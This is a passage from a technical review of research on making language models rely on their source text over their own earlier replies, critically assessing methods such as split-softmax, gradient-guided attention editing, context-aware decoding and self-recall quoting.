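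They then tested whether the content of the earlier replies or just the length of the context caused these errors. For the 96 cases in the three largest groups, they replaced all earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or a collection of code, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge flagged none of the new replies.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was nearly guaranteed. A reply counts as polluted only if it carries something over from an earlier reply, and the filler left nothing to carry over. If GPT-5.2 had written equally bad code for some other reason, the judge should still have answered that nothing had carried over.

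Rerunning only the flagged cases also biases the result toward a drop in errors. GPT-5.2 doesn't write the same reply every time, so some of the 96 errors might have disappeared if it had answered again with the original history. The effect of the filler is better measured by comparing how many errors return with the original history and how many remain with filler. If half of them disappeared in a rerun with the original history, the filler could account for at most the other half.

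The length-matched test by Li and colleagues is better evidence on the same point. They scored whether the final answer was right, which the edit didn't decide in advance, and they didn't select conversations because they contained errors. A more direct test of pollution would change one detail in an old reply, such as the distance setting in the UMAP code, and check whether the same change appears in the new code.

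When its earlier turns contained filler text, GPT-5.2 apologised that its replies had been "unrelated garbage text", although it had written none of it. It accepted the text as its own because the text appeared in its turns, but it did not follow it.

### Choosing which replies to keep

Only some messages depend on the model's earlier replies, so Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether to include those replies in GPT-5.2's context. The classifier uses the length of the history, the type of request and a numerical representation of the text. With this filter, GPT-5.2 kept more than 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens.

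The saving is modest because the classifier predicts only weakly which version the judge will prefer. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the cases it finds with how often the cases it flags are correct, was 0.61 out of 1. The classifier worked for the other three models without retraining, which suggests that whether an old reply is needed depends more on the conversation than on the model. Turn Surgery could supply more exact training examples for such a classifier, but it identifies a harmful reply only after the conversation has ended and someone has scored the result.

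## Ways to shift reliance back to the source

A developer can delete a model's old replies between turns, but not the first half of a summary it is still writing. To make a model rely more on its source partway through an output, researchers have tried raising the attention weights on the source, amplifying the source's effect on next-token probabilities, and putting a copy of the relevant text near the answer.

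### Raising the source's share in every head

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced split-softmax to keep models following their system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before a conversation. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, now an old model, were given different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French," and talked to each other for eight rounds. The researchers put a test question into each round, and a program scored how well the reply followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

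In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If the share fell only because the context grew longer, it would fall with every new token, whoever wrote it. In this head, the other speaker's messages seem to have reduced attention to the prompt more than the model's own text did.

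Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer in which the vectors of generated tokens stay within the span of the prompt's vectors, while a user's tokens add new directions. But the theory doesn't track attention weights, and it fits the experiment poorly because the "user" was a copy of the same model. The plot also covers only one of the model's 1,024 attention heads.

If a head gives the prompt a share *π*, split-softmax raises that share to *π<sup>k</sup>*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and rescales the weights to match:

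$$a'_j = \frac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,a_j \;\;\text{(prompt tokens)}, \qquad a'_j = \frac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,a_j \;\;\text{(all other tokens)}$$

With a share of 0.10 and *k* = 0.5, the new share is 0.32. Each prompt token's weight grows to 3.16 times its old value, and every other weight shrinks to 0.76 times. Suppose a developer applied this to the factory report, and a head gave "March" in the report a weight of 0.01 and "May" in the summary 0.04. The new weights would be 0.032 and 0.030, so "March" would have slightly more weight than "May".

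Split-softmax keeps the relative weights of tokens within the source, so it doesn't pick out the relevant sentence. If the source segment includes an attention sink, most of the extra weight goes to the sink.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before some of the user's messages and with classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the prompt's effect on the output probabilities. Applying any of the three methods more strongly lowered accuracy on MMLU exam questions, so the researchers compared them at strengths that lowered it equally. Split-softmax did as well as the others or better overall. Repeating the prompt worked better late in the conversation, but it used up much of the context. The comparison used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

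### Editing only some heads

Split-softmax treats all heads alike, although more attention to the source goes with more errors in some of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, developed a method called GAME that changes heads in different directions, and only when a classifier flags the text:

1. The model writes eight tokens, and a classifier scores them from the heads' lookback ratios, as in Lookback Lens.
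2. If the score is too low, GAME calculates how the score would change if each head's ratio rose.
3. GAME adds a bias to the attention logits of heads where a higher ratio would raise the score, and subtracts it where a higher ratio would lower the score. It leaves heads with little effect alone.
4. The model writes the eight tokens again. If no attempt passes, GAME keeps the one with the highest score.

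The new attention weights are

$$a = \text{softmax}(s + \eta\,\Delta\,b), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{i}$$

Here *η* is the strength, Δ is 1, 0 or −1 for each head, and *i* is a token's position, counted from the start of the context. Because the classifier is a logistic regression, a head's direction is the sign of its coefficient.

GAME raised the share of Llama-2-7B's XSum summaries that GPT-4o judged free of hallucinations from 49.0% to 59.0%. Giving every head the same bias raised it only to 53.9%, so treating heads differently mattered. Llama-2-7B gained only 1.8 to 3.0 points on another set of news summaries and two sets of questions. Each test had 1,000 examples, so gains that small could be partly chance. Phi-3-mini gained 1.9 to 3.0 points across the four datasets.

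The formula makes it doubtful that these gains came from renewed attention to the article. At *η* = 1, a positive bias multiplies the first token's exponentiated logit by 2.72, the tenth's by 1.11 and the 1,500th's by 1.0007. If "March" were the 1,500th token of the factory report, GAME would hardly change the attention to it. An equal bias on every source token did worse, at 54.3%. GAME may therefore work partly by changing how much attention goes to the first token, which acts as an attention sink.

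Lookback Lens decoding, which only chooses among sampled continuations, did about as well as GAME without changing any weights. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it scored 58.3% on XSum and beat GAME on question answering, 74.2% to 73.2%. GAME's clear advantage was speed, since it took 2.7 seconds per summary and Lookback Lens took 18.9.

Too strong an edit damages the text. When Wang and colleagues applied the bias to every head, ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score, rose from 0.240 to 0.242 at *η* = 1 but fell to 0.083 at *η* = 5. With GAME, strengths above 2 produced nonsense.

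### Contrasting predictions with and without the source

Context-aware decoding leaves the attention weights alone. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, had the model score every possible next token twice, once with the source in its context and once without. They then combined the two scores:

$$z = z_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(z_{\text{with}} - z_{\text{without}})$$

*z* is a token's output logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Setting *ω* to 1 leaves the logits unchanged. Shi and colleagues used 1.5 for summaries and 2 for questions where the source contradicts what the model learned in training. Classifier-free guidance uses the same formula, with the system prompt as the source.

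The method is meant to counter knowledge the model stored during training. In the paper's example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two", which was correct when its training data were written. Without the document, the model relies almost entirely on its training, so the difference between its scores with and without the document isolates what the document adds.

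The gains were large in the models of that time. On questions whose documents contained a deliberately altered answer, LLaMA-30B followed the document 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. On XSum, its score for factual consistency rose from 47.7 to 66.4. But two FLAN-T5 models lost 1.5 and 3.0 points on questions with unaltered documents. Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to the models' earlier training on that dataset. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), which presents a later variant, aims to prevent such regressions.

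The model's own text is present in both runs, so the formula doesn't directly reduce its influence. Suppose that, at the next mention of the closure, the summary adds 2 to the output logit of "May" and the report adds 1.5 to that of "March". If no other months compete and the two effects add up, "May" has a probability of 62%. With *ω* = 2, the report's contribution doubles to 3, and "March" gets 73%. If the report had added only 0.5, doubling it would still leave "May" ahead at 73%.

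Shi and colleagues point out that if the report no longer affects the prediction at all, the two runs give the same prediction and the method changes nothing. Context-aware decoding can therefore only amplify influence the source still has. This could explain why AdaCAD, a related method, improved the first four fifths of Llama's summaries but not the last fifth. It could also explain why classifier-free guidance kept models to their system prompt in the first round but worked less well later, when both runs included the models' own replies.

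### The same contrast for code and reasoning

Tian and Zhang (2024) used the same formula for programming in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*. They replaced chosen prompt tokens with a placeholder instead of removing the source, so every other token kept its position. Both runs again included the code written so far.

In five models, the prompt's share of last-layer attention fell as the generated code grew longer. Across six models, amplifying the prompt's influence raised the solve rate on HumanEval programming problems by an average of 7.4 points. But the amplification was applied only after a model's first program had failed a test, so it couldn't spoil a program that already passed. When no test was available and the amplification was always on, the average gain was 4.7 points. Generation took about 1.27 times as long.

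Amplifying the whole task description helped more than amplifying only the words that programmers had marked as important. Tian and Zhang suggest that different parts of the prompt matter at different steps, so amplifying only some of them can distract the model.

*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) extends this to long reasoning. The model writes one step of a plan, carries it out, and then writes the next. The method amplifies the original question both while the model plans and while it carries out a step. During the second phase, it also amplifies the step itself, which is the model's own text. Despite the paper's title, most of its experiments change output logits instead of attention weights.

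The method also increases the strength when the model is less confident. For each step, it multiplies the base strength by the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of each token written, and keeps the result within a fixed range. For token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the factor is 1.85.

All six models did better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on all six benchmarks, by between 0.3 and 15.4 points. Four of them took 13 to 16 seconds longer per problem, while the other two were faster. To find out which text needed amplifying, the researchers compared several versions on AQuA, a set of algebra questions:

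| Text amplified | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 58.7% |
| Current plan step | 40.9% | 50.0% |
| Question and all plan steps so far | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Question and current plan step | 55.5% | 68.5% |
| Question and current plan step, fixed strength | 47.6% | 62.6% |

Amplifying only the model's own plan step clearly hurt performance. It is less certain whether amplifying the plan step along with the question helps. At a fixed strength, amplifying the question alone scored 48.0% and 62.6%, about the same as amplifying both. For Llama, steering at a fixed strength was worse than not steering at all, so its gain depended on adjusting the strength.

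Part of Phi-4-mini's gain from steering only made up for the drop in score caused by the plan format. The model scored 61.8% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 58.7% when it interleaved planning and action without steering.

Zhang and colleagues also tried PASTA, an existing method that does change attention weights, in heads selected beforehand. With PASTA, an older Llama model scored 2.0 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary reasoning on three kinds of task. They didn't include a version with the same plan format but no steering, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the change in attention.

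### Putting the needed text near the answer

In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to quote the relevant earlier turns before it answers. In their example, a customer asks whether a membership discount applies to a booking. The model quotes the message in which the customer named their membership tier, then two of its own earlier replies, which gave the price and the branch. The method therefore moves attention to relevant text, whether the user or the model wrote it.

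For the training data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the smallest set of turns needed to answer each question, in conversations of 8 to 32 turns. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these examples. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct formatting, a good answer and quoting the right turns. The quoting reward is

$$r = 2.5\,\frac{|Q \cap N|}{|Q \cup N|} - 1.25$$

where *Q* is the set of turns the model quoted and *N* is the set it needed. If the model needs two turns and quotes both plus an irrelevant one, the fraction is 2/3 and the reward is 0.42. A perfect selection earns 1.25.

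On Pang and colleagues' own conversation test, the trained model had an F1 score of 78.4, compared with 75.0 for the best of six other methods, and answered faster. It also led by 2.5 points on SimpleQA, a set of standalone factual questions. Those questions have no earlier turns to quote, so some of the model's advantage must come from something other than recall. Removing the explicit reasoning from the method lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.0%, and that 2.9-point drop is a better estimate of what the quoting contributes.

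A prompt-only version also works on models that outsiders can't retrain. In conversations of at least 24 turns, it raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.3 for Qwen-Max and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V3.

Quoting a statement puts another copy of it right where the model is about to use it. Quoting the factory report would put "March" next to the answer, but quoting the summary would put "May" there. In conversations of 32 turns, the trained model failed to quote a needed turn in 35.9% of its errors and quoted a wrong one in 19.2%.

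A developer can also repeat the source. Zhang and colleagues tested prompts that state the question twice before the model starts reasoning. Scores improved in 26 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, with changes ranging from -5.2 to +5.1 points. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B, repeating the question beat their steering method on two of the six benchmarks. However, the second copy came before the reasoning, so a long reasoning trace still separated it from the answer. Repeating the system prompt throughout a conversation avoids this problem, as does Insight Replay, which restates key conclusions after the reasoning.

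### What a gain says about the cause

Extra attention to the factory report could correct "May" for two reasons, and a higher score is consistent with both. The model's attention to the report may have fallen too low, so the method restores it. Or the summary's sentence may have matched the current text better, so the method overrides a preference the model would have had at any length.

To separate them, researchers could check whether a method helps most where attention had fallen furthest. Tian and Zhang looked for this pattern in programming problems. Their method gained 1.1 points on the third of problems with the shortest prompts and 11.7 points on the third with the longest, which they take as evidence that it counteracts dilution. But for code of the same length, a longer prompt should hold a larger share of attention. The problems with the longest prompts also had more room to improve,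 because only 30.8% of them were solved without the method, compared with 74.3% of those with the shortest.

Their method gave no gain on MMLU, where the answer is a single choice and the model writes almost no text that could dilute the prompt. This fits their explanation, but any method that corrects mistakes made over a long output would also show no gain there.

The timing of the gains in conversations fits less well with the idea that falling attention causes models to drift from their system prompts. If it did, split-softmax should have had its greatest advantage in late rounds, but repeating the prompt did better there. Li and colleagues say their measurements show only that drift and falling attention occur together.

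The opposite experiment would be more informative. Researchers could take a summary that correctly says March, lower the report's attention share to the level seen in wrong summaries, and check whether the model writes "May" instead. Masking retrieval heads did make models give wrong answers, but it blocked those heads completely, which is a far larger change than the gradual decline in attention to the source during a long output.

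Many of the remaining errors have other causes. Zhang and colleagues examined 300 failed problems by hand and attributed 42% of the failures to flawed reasoning, 30% to misunderstanding the problem and 21.5% to calculation mistakes. In 38.8% of the errors in Pang and colleagues' 32-turn conversations, the model had recalled the right turns, so the right text was beside the wrong answer.

### What less weight on the model's own text costs

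Any method that raises the source's share of attention takes weight from other text. In the split-softmax example, every token of the model's own summary loses 24% of its weight, including the words that show which points it has already covered. More attention to the report also won't help when a user asks for a shorter second paragraph, because that request is about the model's own text.

The losses are likely to be greatest for information that exists only in the model's earlier output, such as a running count or a half-finished program.

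The tests of split-softmax, GAME and context-aware decoding would mostly miss such losses because they use exam questions, short answers, news summaries and simple instructions, none of which require a model to build on much of its own work. A fuller test would add follow-up requests about an earlier reply and check a long summary for repetition, contradictions and claims that the source doesn't support.

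Quoting lets the model choose from both texts instead of giving either one a fixed boost. It also avoids a risk of training on planted errors, which can teach a model to distrust its earlier replies. But quoting depends on the model choosing the report's sentence over its own when the two disagree. Pang and colleagues rewarded the model for finding the turns needed for an answer, not for resolving contradictions between them.
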